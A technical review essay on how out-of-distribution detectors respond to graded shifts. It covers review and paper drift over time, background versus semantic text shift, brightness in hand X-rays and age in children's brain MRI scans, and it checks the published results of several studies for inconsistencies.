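### Years are an uneven scale

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rises from the chance level of 50 to 76.8 in 2014, with about four fifths of the rise coming after 2011. If the scores for each year follow normal curves with the same spread, the average score was only 0.2 standard deviations above its 2005 level in 2011, but 1.0 above it in 2014. A study that stopped in 2011 would therefore have found little effect of the year of writing, and comparing only 2005 with 2014 would not have shown how abruptly the scores changed.

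The early part of the curve isn't steady either, as the AUROC falls from 56.8 in 2007 to 53.7 in 2009 even though 2009 is farther from 2005. With 3,000 reviews per group, sampling error alone would usually produce a difference of less than a point. This error could be larger if many reviews in a group came from the same readers or were about the same books. Otherwise, the 2007 reviews really did differ more from the 2005 reviews than the 2009 reviews did.

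The jump in 2012 and 2013 could reflect a change in how people wrote, in who wrote reviews or in how the collection was put together. Whatever the cause, the text changes more in some years than in others, so the number of years between two sets of reviews is a poor measure of how much the text has changed. It is still useful to an operator deciding how often to retrain a classifier.

Newer collections also change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) represents the content of documents from three large collections of web text, used to train language models, as lists of numbers and tracks the average position of each year's documents. The drift within a single collection grew about as large as the distance between two of the collections in 2013. The estimated probability that a document was written by AI rose sharply in recent years, so a year of drift now may differ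 in kind from a year of drift a decade ago. Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that detectors of AI-written text trained on data from 2010 gradually got worse at judging human writing up to 2020.

### Changing one property of the text at a time

The year of a review affects its length, vocabulary and subject all at once. Arora and colleagues tried to separate such changes by dividing the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features, $\phi_s$, help to predict the label, as "beautifully" does in a review. Background features, $\phi_b$, are equally common under every label, as "movie" and "book" might be. If the two groups are independent, Bayes' rule gives

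$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\propto p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label $y$, so no change in background features, however large, affects an ideal classifier's confidence. Arora and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in 200 dimensions, where a confidence-based detector did no better as they moved the background features farther from their original values.

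They compared MSP with a detector based on a language model, which gives a probability to each word in a text based on the words before it. Its score is the perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of words or word pieces. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A high value suggests unusual text. For the language model, Arora and colleagues used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and for MSP they used a classifier built on RoBERTa, with 110 million. They trained both further on the in-distribution text.

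To create a background shift, the researchers added unrelated text to short movie reviews. The in-distribution reviews got passages from Wikipedia, and the shifted reviews got passages from online comments. The passages ranged from 25 to 200 words and were matched in length across the two groups, so length alone could not identify the shifted reviews. The perplexity detector's AUROC rose as the passages grew longer, while MSP responded much less.

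The semantic shift experiment used news stories in about 40 categories, with ten categories at a time moved from the in-distribution data to the shifted data. MSP improved as more categories were moved, and it was more sensitive to the change than perplexity was. But removing categories also leaves the classifier with fewer labels to choose from, which may make it more confident on familiar stories, so part of MSP's improvement could come from an easier classification task.

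Tests on existing datasets mostly agreed with these results. With short movie reviews as the in-distribution data and reviews of local businesses as the shifted data, perplexity reached an AUROC of 98.7 and MSP reached 57.5. When the task was to separate news stories in five familiar categories from stories in 36 unfamiliar ones, MSP reached 78.9 and perplexity 60.2. A larger RoBERTa model with 355 million parameters largely closed the gap between MSP and perplexity on one background shift, from movie reviews to business reviews. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned some background features. MSP's weakness in small networks may therefore not carry over fully to larger ones.

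The shift in the Amazon reviews is hard to classify as either background or semantic. Review length looks like a background feature, but the share of opinion words is directly related to the label. A pure background shift would have left an ideal classifier's MSP at 50. The fall to 38.2 suggests either that semantic features also changed or that the Transformer had learned to rely on background features such as length.

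Perplexity might not have done better on those reviews, because its AUROC can also fall below 50. Arora and colleagues took sentence pairs and added "and true is true" five times to one sentence in each. The language model predicted the repetition easily, and the AUROC was 19.6. If short reviews rely on stock phrases, a language model trained on reviews from 2005 might likewise predict those from 2014 unusually well.

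Length causes a more extreme failure if the detector uses the total probability of a text instead of the average per word. Each added word lowers the total, so a long text looks less likely than a short one. With full-length movie reviews as the in-distribution data and reviews of one or two sentences as the shifted data, this score had an AUROC near zero. Perplexity avoids this by dividing by the number of words, $T$, and had an AUROC of 96.9 on the same datasets.

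### Research papers from 2018 to 2020

A newer test of the effect of time gave the opposite result from the one for book reviews. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors on networks of linked texts. One network contains 169,343 computer science papers from the online archive arXiv, linked by citations. The classifier assigns each paper to one of 40 subject areas.

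The in-distribution papers date from 1960 to 2015. The three shifted groups, each labelled by its final year in the results, cover 2017–2018, 2018–2019 and 2019–2020. For each group, Wang and colleagues included only citations that existed by the end of the period, so the detector could not use later links. A fixed language network turned each title and abstract into 384 numbers. A graph network then combined these numbers with those of neighbouring papers to classify each paper by subject area, with 67.8% accuracy on in-distribution papers.

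| Detector | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.8 | 40.9 | 42.6 |
| MSP | 56.6 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| Energy | 58.7 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| NodeSafe | 66.6 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| TNT-OOD | 65.6 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

Only the Mahalanobis detector scores below 50, and it does so in all three groups. Every other detector in the table improves with the later groups, mostly in the last step. The energy detector, for example, gains 0.6 points between 2018 and 2019 and 5.8 points between 2019 and 2020. The date ranges share their end years, which may have made neighbouring groups more alike.

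The best detectors use the citations as well as the text. GNNSafe, the simplest of them, starts with each paper's energy score $e_i$ and repeatedly mixes it with the average score of the paper's neighbours:

$$e_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha e_i+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{e}_{\text{neighbours}}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and repeated the averaging step three times. A paper with an energy of −5 whose neighbours average −3 moves to −4 after one step, which makes it look more unusual. If new papers tend to cite other new papers, averaging strengthens a signal that is weak in any single paper. In the 2020 group, averaging raised the AUROC from 65.1 for plain energy to 75.5. NodeSafe refines GNNSafe by limiting extreme energy scores. TNT-OOD, Wang and colleagues' own method, also checks whether a paper's text fits its place in the network.

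Averaging over neighbours can also make a good detector much worse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the citation links with artificial ones, plain energy had an AUROC of 99.9 and GNNSafe had only 18.6. The method does not help with unlinked texts, such as those in the Amazon sweep.

The opposite results for reviews and papers probably have to do with the classification task. Later book reviews stated their verdicts more plainly, which made sentiment easier to judge. Confidence fell on later research papers, possibly because new terms and topics made subject areas harder to tell apart. Accuracy on the later papers would help to test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the in-distribution papers.

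The Mahalanobis result is harder to explain. An AUROC below 50 means later papers tended to lie closer to the nearest class mean than older papers. One possible explanation is a change in the mix of subjects. If a larger share of later papers belonged to subjects whose papers lie close together, the average distance would fall even if the writing within each subject had become less similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues used whatever papers each period contained, while Park and colleagues balanced the classes in their later groups.

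The 2025 test is newer than the Amazon sweep, but its models are not large. The fixed language network has 22.7 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the smaller RoBERTa model that Arora and colleagues used in 2021. Wang and colleagues tried two commercial language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as detectors for papers and articles from unseen classes, but did not test them on the change over time.

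## Brightness in hand X-rays

In Park and colleagues' third sweep, which varies the brightness of hand X-rays, the confidence-based detectors and the Mahalanobis detector all respond to the shift, though MSP needs a much larger change than the others. In the earlier sweeps, the confidence-based detectors worked on faces and failed on book reviews, while the Mahalanobis detector did the reverse.

The images come from RSNA Bone Age, a collection of children's left-hand X-rays that the Radiological Society of North America used for a 2017 contest. Park and colleagues took patients aged 10 to 12 and trained a ResNet18 to label each hand as a boy's or a girl's. The model labelled 93.0% of test images correctly. The in-distribution data were 3,000 unmodified images (brightness factor 1.0). Each shifted group had X-rays of 200 boys and 200 girls, digitally darkened or brightened by a factor between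 0 and 4.5.

A brightness factor normally multiplies every pixel value, and any result above the maximum becomes white. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a factor of 2 turns a pixel of 60 into 120 and every pixel above 127 into white. Bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so it is among the first to lose detail as the factor increases.

The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the unmodified images, averaged over five training runs.

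| Brightness factor | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis after modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 93.7 | 98.0 |
| 0.4 | 55.7 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 64.5 | 74.6 |
| 0.8 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| 1.2 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| 1.4 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| 1.6 | 58.5 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| 2.0 | 62.5 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
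| 2.5 | 66.5 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| 3.0 | 75.1 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| 4.0 | 83.4 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 98.4 |

The Mahalanobis detector reaches 98.2 at a brightness factor of 4.5. It passes 75 by a factor of 1.6, while MSP does not reach 75 until a factor of 3. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmodified images, ODIN detects 55.2% of the images at a factor of 2, Mahalanobis 36.0% and MSP 11.5%. MSP detects only 18.9% at a factor of 4.5.

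Park and colleagues' plots of the features suggest why both kinds of detector work here. As the images got brighter, their features moved towards the space between the two classes, which lowers confidence, and towards the outer edge of the training clusters, which increases distance.

### Darkening and brightening

Whether darkening or brightening is easier to detect depends on how one measures the change. Brightness factors of 0.2 and 1.8 both differ from the training value by 0.8, and the Mahalanobis detector scores 93.7 on the darker images and 82.1 on the brighter ones. But 0.2 is a fivefold reduction, while 1.8 is less than a doubling. For equal ratios, the detector scores higher on the brighter images, with 79.5 when brightness is divided by 2.5 and 91.9 when it is multiplied by 2.5. A plot with the factor on its horizontal axis therefore makes the detector look more sensitive to darkening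 than a plot of ratios would.

A brightness factor of 0 turns every X-ray into the same black rectangle, so a detector must give them all the same score and catch either all or none. This explains an odd figure in Park and colleagues' appendix, where MSP catches 40.0% of black images with a standard deviation of 54.8. Catching every image in two of the five runs and none in the other three would produce those values. MSP's AUROC of 93.9 means that the classifier was less confident about a black rectangle than about roughly 94% of real hand X-rays, just short of the 95% that the threshold requires.

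The modified training loss, which fixed the Mahalanobis detector's failure on faces, helps mainly with dark X-rays. At a brightness factor of 0.2, it raises the catch rate from 50.2% to 93.6%. For slightly bright images, it lowers the AUROC by three or four points, about the same as the spread between runs. Unlike on faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the variance and correlation terms. At a factor of 0.4, these terms give an AUROC of 88.4 without the distance term, while the distance term alone lowers the AUROC from 79.5 to 74.4.

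Using all layers of the network helps with bright images, raising the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC at a brightness factor of 2 from 85.8 to 96.6. The all-layer Gram-matrix detector's AUROC is 37.9 at a factor of 0.8, 61.9 at 0.6 and 99.0 at 0.4. This detector penalizes values outside the range seen in training. A slightly darker image probably produces smaller values, which are less likely to exceed the top of that range, so it looks more ordinary than an unmodified image. With further darkening, the values would fall below the bottom of the range and the score would rise steeply.

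SSD+, the detector that learns by comparing altered copies of images, did best on small changes in brightness, scoring 62.3 at 0.8 and 83.8 at 1.4. But its network labelled only 71.9% of hands correctly, so a hospital that wanted this sensitivity would have to use a separate network to classify the X-rays.

### Clusters in place of classes

The Mahalanobis detector needs class labels to compute its class means, so it can't be used without modification on a network that predicts a number, such as a patient's age. Dua and colleagues designed TAPUDD (Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection) to remove this requirement. It uses the features of an already trained network.

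TAPUDD first fits a Gaussian mixture model to the training features, which divides them into $K$ bell-shaped clusters without using any labels. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new input to each cluster and keeps the smallest:

$$S_K(x)=-\min_{c}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Each cluster has its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, whereas the original detector uses one matrix for all classes. Dua and colleagues illustrate the difference with two artificial classes that have two features each. The features have a correlation of −0.8 in the first class and +0.8 in the second, and all variances are 1. A shared matrix averages the correlations to zero. Under that matrix, a point 1.5 above the first class's mean on both features has a squared distance of 4.5 from the mean, the same as a point 1.5 above on one feature and 1.5 below on the other. With the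 class's own matrix, the squared distance is 22.5 for the first point, which goes against the negative correlation, and 2.5 for the second, which follows it.

The best number of clusters isn't known in advance, and Dua and colleagues found that it varied between tasks. TAPUDD therefore repeats the calculation for twelve values of $K$ (1 to 10, 16 and 32) and averages the scores. A variant called "seesaw" checks whether most of the twelve scores are high or low and averages only the eight highest or eight lowest. The variants performed similarly.

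Dua and colleagues tested TAPUDD on a longer brightness sweep, up to a factor of 6.5. They used all 12,611 images in the collection, covering ages 0 to 20, and averaged over ten training runs. With a gender classifier, TAPUDD did about as well as the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, scoring 56.0 against 55.4 at a factor of 1.2, 81.4 against 81.6 at 2.0, and 98.9 against 99.2 at 6.5. Separate covariance matrices evidently made little difference on real X-rays, so TAPUDD's benefit is that it needs no labels.

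### Two measures of uncertainty that disagree

For the second task, Dua and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to predict the patient's age, with an average error of 0.8 years on unmodified images. They compared TAPUDD with methods that estimate how uncertain a prediction is. A deep ensemble uses several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting points, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network to make many predictions for the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measures uncertainty by how much the predictions vary.

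| Brightness factor | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | TAPUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 57.0 | 45.5 | 88.8 |
| 0.8 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| 1.2 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 57.8 |
| 1.6 | 58.6 | 44.5 | 78.6 |
| 2.0 | 75.8 | 38.4 | 91.7 |
| 2.5 | 95.6 | 31.1 | 97.4 |
| 4.5 | 100.0 | 14.9 | 99.7 |
| 6.5 | 100.0 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

Dua and colleagues write that the performance of all the baselines rises with the shift, but their table shows dropout's AUROC falling almost steadily as images get brighter. Its AUROC of 7.0% on very bright images means that they have a smaller spread of predictions than unmodified ones in 93% of pairs. The network's age estimates become more stable as the hand disappears into white, so a doctor who used the spread as an error bar would get the narrowest bars on the least readable X-rays. At a threshold that lets 95% of unmodified images pass,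 dropout misses every image with a brightness factor of 2.5 or more.

The most likely explanation is that dropout only measures how much a prediction changes when some of the network's units are switched off. If a washed-out image activates few of the units that respond to bone, switching them off changes little, and the network returns nearly the same age each time. A black rectangle, which also has no bone detail, gives almost the same AUROC, 6.9. Separately trained networks may each return a stable age for such an image, but those ages need not match, so the ensemble's disagreement grows. The published scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Dua and colleagues also don't report the spread over repeated runs for either baseline, so another dropout network might behave differently.

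The deep ensemble has an AUROC of 100 at the bright end but performs poorly at the dark end. At a brightness factor of 0.2, its AUROC is 57.0, compared with 88.8 for TAPUDD.

One set of figures in the same study must contain an error. For age prediction with a single clustering of eight clusters, the reported AUROC at a factor of 6.5 is 99.8, but the detector misses 54.1% of the shifted images when it accepts 95% of the unmodified ones. Every missed image scores as more ordinary than at least 5% of the unmodified images. AUROC is the percentage of pairs, each with one shifted and one unmodified image, that the detector ranks correctly. The missed images put at least 2.7% of pairs in the wrong order, so the AUROC can't be above 97.3. The figures for TAPUDD, which averages over the twelve clusterings, are consistent by the same check.

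### Why ODIN scored 95.0 in one study and 69.5 in the other

At a brightness factor of 2.5, Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.0 for ODIN, while Dua and colleagues report 69.5. Both studies used the same collection, the same kind of network and the same classification task. Their results for the other detectors agree fairly well, at 66.5 and 69.5 for MSP and 91.9 and 90.4 for Mahalanobis. In Dua and colleagues' study, ODIN's AUROC is within 0.1 of MSP's at every brightness level.

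With two classes, temperature can't change ODIN's ranking, so only its small change to the input can set it apart from MSP. If $g(x)$ is the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one, the softmax score at temperature $T$ is

$$S(x;T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)/T}}$$

The score increases with the gap $g$ at any temperature. Images with gaps of 1 and 3 score 0.731 and 0.953 at $T=1$, and 0.50025 and 0.50075 at $T=1{,}000$. Raising the temperature brings the scores much closer together but doesn't change their order.

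With a third class, temperature could change which image scores higher. Suppose one image's top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 15, and another's exceeds both others by 3. At $T=1$ the second image scores higher, 0.91 against 0.73. At $T=1{,}000$ the first scores higher, because a high temperature makes the score depend on the average gap, which is 8 for the first image and 3 for the second.

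With two classes, the direction in which ODIN moves each pixel doesn't depend on temperature either, since the score rises exactly when the gap does. To a first approximation, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ gives a new gap of

$$g(\tilde{x})\approx g(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The sum measures how sensitive the gap is to the pixels. Suppose an ordinary X-ray and a bright one both have a gap of 3, but their sums are 200 and 50. MSP gives them the same score. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, ODIN raises their gaps to 5 and 3.5, so it ranks the bright image as more unusual. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, ODIN ranks images the same way MSP does.

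Park and colleagues followed the procedure in *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which tries six nonzero values of $\varepsilon$, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and keeps the one that gives in-distribution images the highest total score. Dua and colleagues' appendix describes how they trained the gender classifier but gives no value of $\varepsilon$ for the X-rays. The near-identical results for ODIN and MSP suggest that they used zero or a value too small to matter.

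The two studies also differed in other ways, such as the patients' ages and the length of training. But those differences would affect MSP and Mahalanobis too, and they wouldn't make two detectors match at every level of brightness. The 95.0 is therefore the better estimate of how well ODIN can do with these images, because the 69.5 is in effect a second measurement of MSP.

Rounding could account for the remaining differences of 0.1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit gap above about 17 gives an MSP of exactly 1, so the most confident images tie. A temperature of 1,000 keeps their scores distinct.

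Hsu and colleagues also proposed a detector that hardly responded to brightness. Their network expresses each logit as a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is a learned quantity intended to reflect whether the input looks in-distribution. The detector uses the largest $h_i(x)$ as its score. In Park and colleagues' sweep, it stayed between 48 and 52 at every level except complete blackness. This may be because the network's response to brightness went into $g(x)$, which the score leaves out.

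### How the trained task changes detection

TAPUDD's results differ between the age and gender tasks, although the X-rays and the basic network are the same. At a brightness factor of 2, its AUROC is 91.7 with the age network and 81.4 with the gender network. At 0.4, its AUROC is higher with the gender network, at 70.1 compared with 66.6. The networks also had different learning rates, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

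Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, directly tested how the task affects out-of-distribution detection. They trained networks on fetal ultrasound images from one collection for four tasks: identifying the body part shown, the scanner model, the image file type, and the mother's weight group. They combined each task with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random seeds, which made 160 networks, all based on ResNet-50.

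Two sets of images from other sites tested changes in image quality. Both showed the same four body parts, but one set came from scanners similar to those in the training data and the other from less advanced machines in African clinics. Networks trained to name the scanner detected both shifts best with almost every measure of uncertainty. Wong and colleagues suggest that this task makes a network sensitive to texture and noise. Networks trained to name body parts are the ones a clinic would want, but they were almost never the best detectors.

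When the shift was in anatomy, with images of other body parts from the same collection, the body-part networks did best by a wide margin. On similar images from another site, the scanner networks were slightly ahead again, possibly because the equipment or its settings had also changed.

Wong and colleagues then measured whether the same scores could prevent mistakes. They let the body-part classifier abstain on its most uncertain images and computed its accuracy on the rest. Uncertainty from the body-part networks generally worked better than uncertainty from the scanner networks. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still be easy to classify, so withholding it can discard a correct answer. Hospitals may need different detectors for noticing changes in equipment and for choosing which doubtful cases to refer to a doctor.

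These comparisons were between whole collections and had no graded attribute, so they don't show how the curves in a severity sweep would move. They do suggest that a gender classifier is an arbitrary choice for detecting brightness. If X-ray machines produce images of different brightness, a network trained to tell the machines apart might respond to much smaller changes.

Training can also remove a detector's sensitivity to brightness. Dua and colleagues trained SSD, a version of SSD+ that uses no labels, on CIFAR-10 photographs and randomly varied their brightness during training. When the brightness factors ranged from 0.6 to 1.4, the detector failed to flag images in that range. When they ranged from 0 to 2, it failed to flag even extremely dark and bright images. Developers often vary brightness this way to make a classifier more robust, but a detector that uses the classifier's features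 can then fail to flag X-rays from a machine that needs adjusting.

### How natural is a brightness factor?

Changing brightness in software is a cleaner experiment than sorting faces by age. Dua and colleagues appear to have used the same test images at every brightness level, since all the detectors in the gender task score exactly 50.0 at a factor of 1.0 in every run. Differences between patients therefore can't explain the curves, whereas differences between photographs might explain those in the face sweep.

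Radiology researchers use similar edits to imitate clinical variation. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024) describes a stress test of the program that won the 2017 contest. The researchers rotated and flipped X-rays, changed their brightness and contrast, inverted them and lowered their resolution. They call these changes "clinically plausible" and found that the program was not robust to them. According to *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models Building Resilient Radiology Models*, a summary of the research, the error in estimated bone age differed significantly between altered and unaltered images in 15 of 21 comparisons. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* quotes the researchers, who point out that clinics have no standard for processing images after taking them.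 If one hospital's software displays the same exposure more brightly than another's, a brightness factor imitates the difference reasonably well. It imitates a change in the exposure itself less well, because exposure also affects noise.

The ends of the sweeps are unrealistic. At a factor of 4.5, every pixel above 56 on the 255-point scale becomes white, and at 6.5 every pixel above 39 does. A technician would notice such images without help, so results at these levels matter little in practice, even though they raise a detector's average over the sweep. A detector would be useful for subtler changes, and at factors between 0.6 and 1.6, the standard Mahalanobis detector in Park and colleagues' study scores between 53 and 77.

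Changes in brightness are probably hard to detect partly because unmodified X-rays already differ in brightness, so an image brightened by a fifth may be no brighter than many in the training set. Neither sweep includes a detector that just computes the average pixel value, which is the obvious comparison. For a hospital worried specifically about brightness, that detector might work as well as any of the neural network scores.

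## Age in children's brain scans

In the face, review and X-ray sweeps, most detectors took their scores from a network trained for another task, such as telling boys' hands from girls'. In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) instead trained a detector directly on the images, without class labels, and tested it on brain scans of children of four ages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged almost all scans of one-year-olds and about 70% of scans of six-year-olds as out-of-distribution.

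### How the detector works

The method starts from the density $p(x)$, which is high for images like those in the training set and low for others. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, shows how to change each pixel to make the image more typical as quickly as possible. Statisticians call this gradient the "score", but it is different from the score that a detector gives an input. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gradient at $x$ is $-x$, so its length is 0.5 at an ordinary value of 0.5 and 4 at an outlier of 4.

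Nobody can write down the density of brain scans, but a network can learn its gradient by learning to remove noise. During training, Mahmood and colleagues added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image $x$, which gave a noisy image $\tilde{x}$, and penalized the network $s$ for the squared error

$$\left\|\,s(\tilde{x},\sigma)+\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\sigma^2}\,\right\|^2$$

The error is smallest when the network's output points from the noisy image back to the clean one. The network is not given the clean image, so it learns to point towards nearby regions where ordinary images are most common.

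One noise level isn't enough. An outlier can sit on a small peak of its own, where the density is low but the gradient is close to zero. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary values around 10, some outliers around 30 and a small cluster of outliers around 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 flattens the small cluster without connecting it to the ordinary values. At 20, the blurred density around 50 slopes towards 10, so those outliers get larger gradients, but the ones around 30 overlap with the ordinary values. The researchers therefore used ten noise levels, from 0.01 to 1, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

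Each image yields ten gradients, and the detector keeps only their lengths:

$$v(x)=\big(\|s(x,\sigma_1)\|,\dots,\|s(x,\sigma_{10})\|\big)$$

A second model then learns which combinations of the ten gradient lengths are common among ordinary scans. In the main version, this is a Gaussian mixture model, the same kind of clustering that TAPUDD uses, and an image counts as unusual if its combination has a low probability. An image can therefore be flagged for gradients that are too short as well as too long. This gives some protection against the way MSP failed on book reviews, where the shifted inputs looked more ordinary than the training data.

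Mahmood and colleagues also tried two alternatives for the second model. One is a normalizing flow, a network that turns the data into a normal distribution through a series of reversible steps, which lets it compute a probability for each input. The other uses a KD tree, a data structure for finding close neighbours quickly, to measure how far an image's ten lengths are from the nearest ones in the training set.

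### Results from age 1 to age 6

The in-distribution data were 3,500 MRI scans of children aged 9 to 11 from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States. Mahmood and colleagues took three horizontal slices from the middle of each brain and shrank them to 90 by 110 pixels. They trained the detector on about 10,000 slices and kept about 1,000 for testing. The shifted data were scans of children aged 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 500 scans for each age, from the Early Brain Development Study (EBDS) at the University of North Carolina. They used none of these younger children's scans in training and kept the settings from their earlier experiments on photographs.

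Mahmood and colleagues compared their detector with two others. One was a ResNet-50 trained to tell one-year-olds from the 9-to-11-year-olds. The other was f-AnoGAN, which tries to redraw each scan as an ordinary one and flags those it redraws badly. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the percentage of young children's scans that pass as ordinary when the threshold lets 95% of the older children's scans pass. They call these missed scans false positives.

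| Age | Gaussian mixture | Flow | KD tree | ResNet-50 | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 (0.2) | 99.9 (0.2) | 99.3 (2.5) | 100.0 (0.0) | 72.4 (94.0) |
| 2 | 99.7 (0.6) | 99.7 (0.6) | 98.9 (3.6) | 64.8 (41.9) | 90.6 (62.7) |
| 4 | 96.1 (23.7) | 97.3 (12.2) | 95.7 (18.6) | 80.0 (45.0) | 87.9 (60.9) |
| 6 | 95.0 (30.5) | 94.3 (28.9) | 91.6 (39.2) | 81.5 (44.9) | 74.6 (78.1) |

The mixture version's AUROC falls by only five points from age 1 to age 6, but the share of scans it misses rises from 0.2% to 30.5%. Mahmood and colleagues write that the flow and the KD tree perform equally well. This is roughly true at ages 1 and 2, but at age 6 the KD tree misses ten percentage points more than the flow. At age 4 the flow misses about half as many scans as the mixture does. With 500 scans, this gap is too large to be sampling error. The published figures include no spread over repeated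 runs, however, so the gap could depend on the training run.

The ResNet-50's drop from 100.0 at age 1 to 64.8 at age 2 probably comes from a change in how the researchers scored it. They used the network's output for the one-year-old class at age 1 and MSP at the other ages. A two-year-old's brain looks much like a one-year-old's, so the network may well have put it in that class with high confidence, which under MSP indicates an ordinary input. Scans of four- and six-year-olds would more often fall between the two classes. If the researchers had used the output for the one-year-old class throughout, the ResNet-50 would probably have done much better at age 2.

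### Why age is easier to detect here than in faces

Distance-based detectors that used a gender classifier's last layer could barely tell infants' faces from those of 26-year-olds. Brain scans may be easier partly because the brain changes so much in childhood. Mahmood and colleagues point to visible differences in brain size, brain structure and image contrast. According to *Cortical growth from infancy to adolescence in preterm and term-born children* (2023), the area and thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, change rapidly in the first two years and more slowly afterwards. This fits the small difference in detection between ages 4 and 6, but less obviously the large difference between ages 2 and 4, since the fastest growth is over by age 2.

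The sweep also leaves out the smallest age shifts, which are the hardest to detect. It includes nobody aged 7 or 8, so even the oldest shifted group is at least three years younger than the training children. It therefore has no equivalent to the flat start of the face sweep, where every detector scored near 50.

The detector's training probably helps too. The gender classifier had lost most information about age by its last layer, but a network trained to remove noise has to model the whole image, including brain size and the contrast between tissues. How much this matters is unclear, because Mahmood and colleagues didn't test the Mahalanobis detector on brain scans, and Park and colleagues didn't test multiscale score matching on faces.

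The same method did less well on some differences that are obvious to people. When Mahmood and colleagues trained the mixture version on pictures of clothing, it had an AUROC of 82.6 for handwritten digits. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, it had an AUROC of 95.5 for house numbers. The AUROC for telling the brains of six-year-olds from those of 9-to-11-year-olds was about the same, at 95.0. That seems too high for a few years of brain development alone, so it makes sense to look for other differences between the groups.

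### Different studies, different scanners

The older and younger children came from different studies and seem to have been scanned on different scanner models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional brain growth trajectories across the first decade of life*, report that all the EBDS scans they used from children up to age 6 came from two Siemens models, the Allegra and the Tim Trio. ABCD used the Siemens Prisma and scanners from General Electric and Philips, according to *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* (2026).

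Echo time, a scan setting that affects how bright each tissue looks, also differed. It was between 3.74 and 4.38 milliseconds in the EBDS scans. For ABCD, *Multi-ancestry phenome-wide association of complement component 4 variation* gives values between 2 and 2.9 milliseconds.

Networks can easily detect differences between scanners. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (2023), three networks learned to identify a scanner's manufacturer from brain scans, with an average accuracy above 98% on three of four datasets. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank scans from six sites to a grid of 12 by 12 by 12 points. A simple classifier could still identify the site, with a score of 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same images explained only 7% of the variation in age. However, Rahbar trained the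 classifier to identify the site and left the skull in the images, so a detector without such training might respond less to the scanner. Age differences would also be easier to detect between toddlers and ten-year-olds.

Mahmood and colleagues do not report checking whether the scanner affected their results. If its effect were the same at every age, it couldn't explain why detection gets worse from age 1 to age 6, so the detector probably does respond to age. But the scanner could still raise the scores at every age, and six-year-olds scanned on ABCD's machines might score well below 95.

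The effect may also vary with age. *Sex differences in brain-behavior relationships in the first two years of life* describes a subset of the EBDS children in which the Allegra made 79% of the scans at age 1 and 68% at age 2. If the share of the newer Trio kept growing, and its images look more like ABCD's, the change in scanners could explain part of the decline in detection. Sleep is another possible cause. The EBDS children slept through their scans at ages 1 and 2 but were awake from age 4, when the share of missed scans jumps. Children who are awake probably move more, and the ABCD children may have moved more too.

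Researchers could test this within EBDS, which also scanned children at ages 8 and 10. If the detector responds only to age, EBDS ten-year-olds should get an AUROC near 50. Most of these later scans came from a Prisma scanner, so the best test would use the minority from the older scanners.

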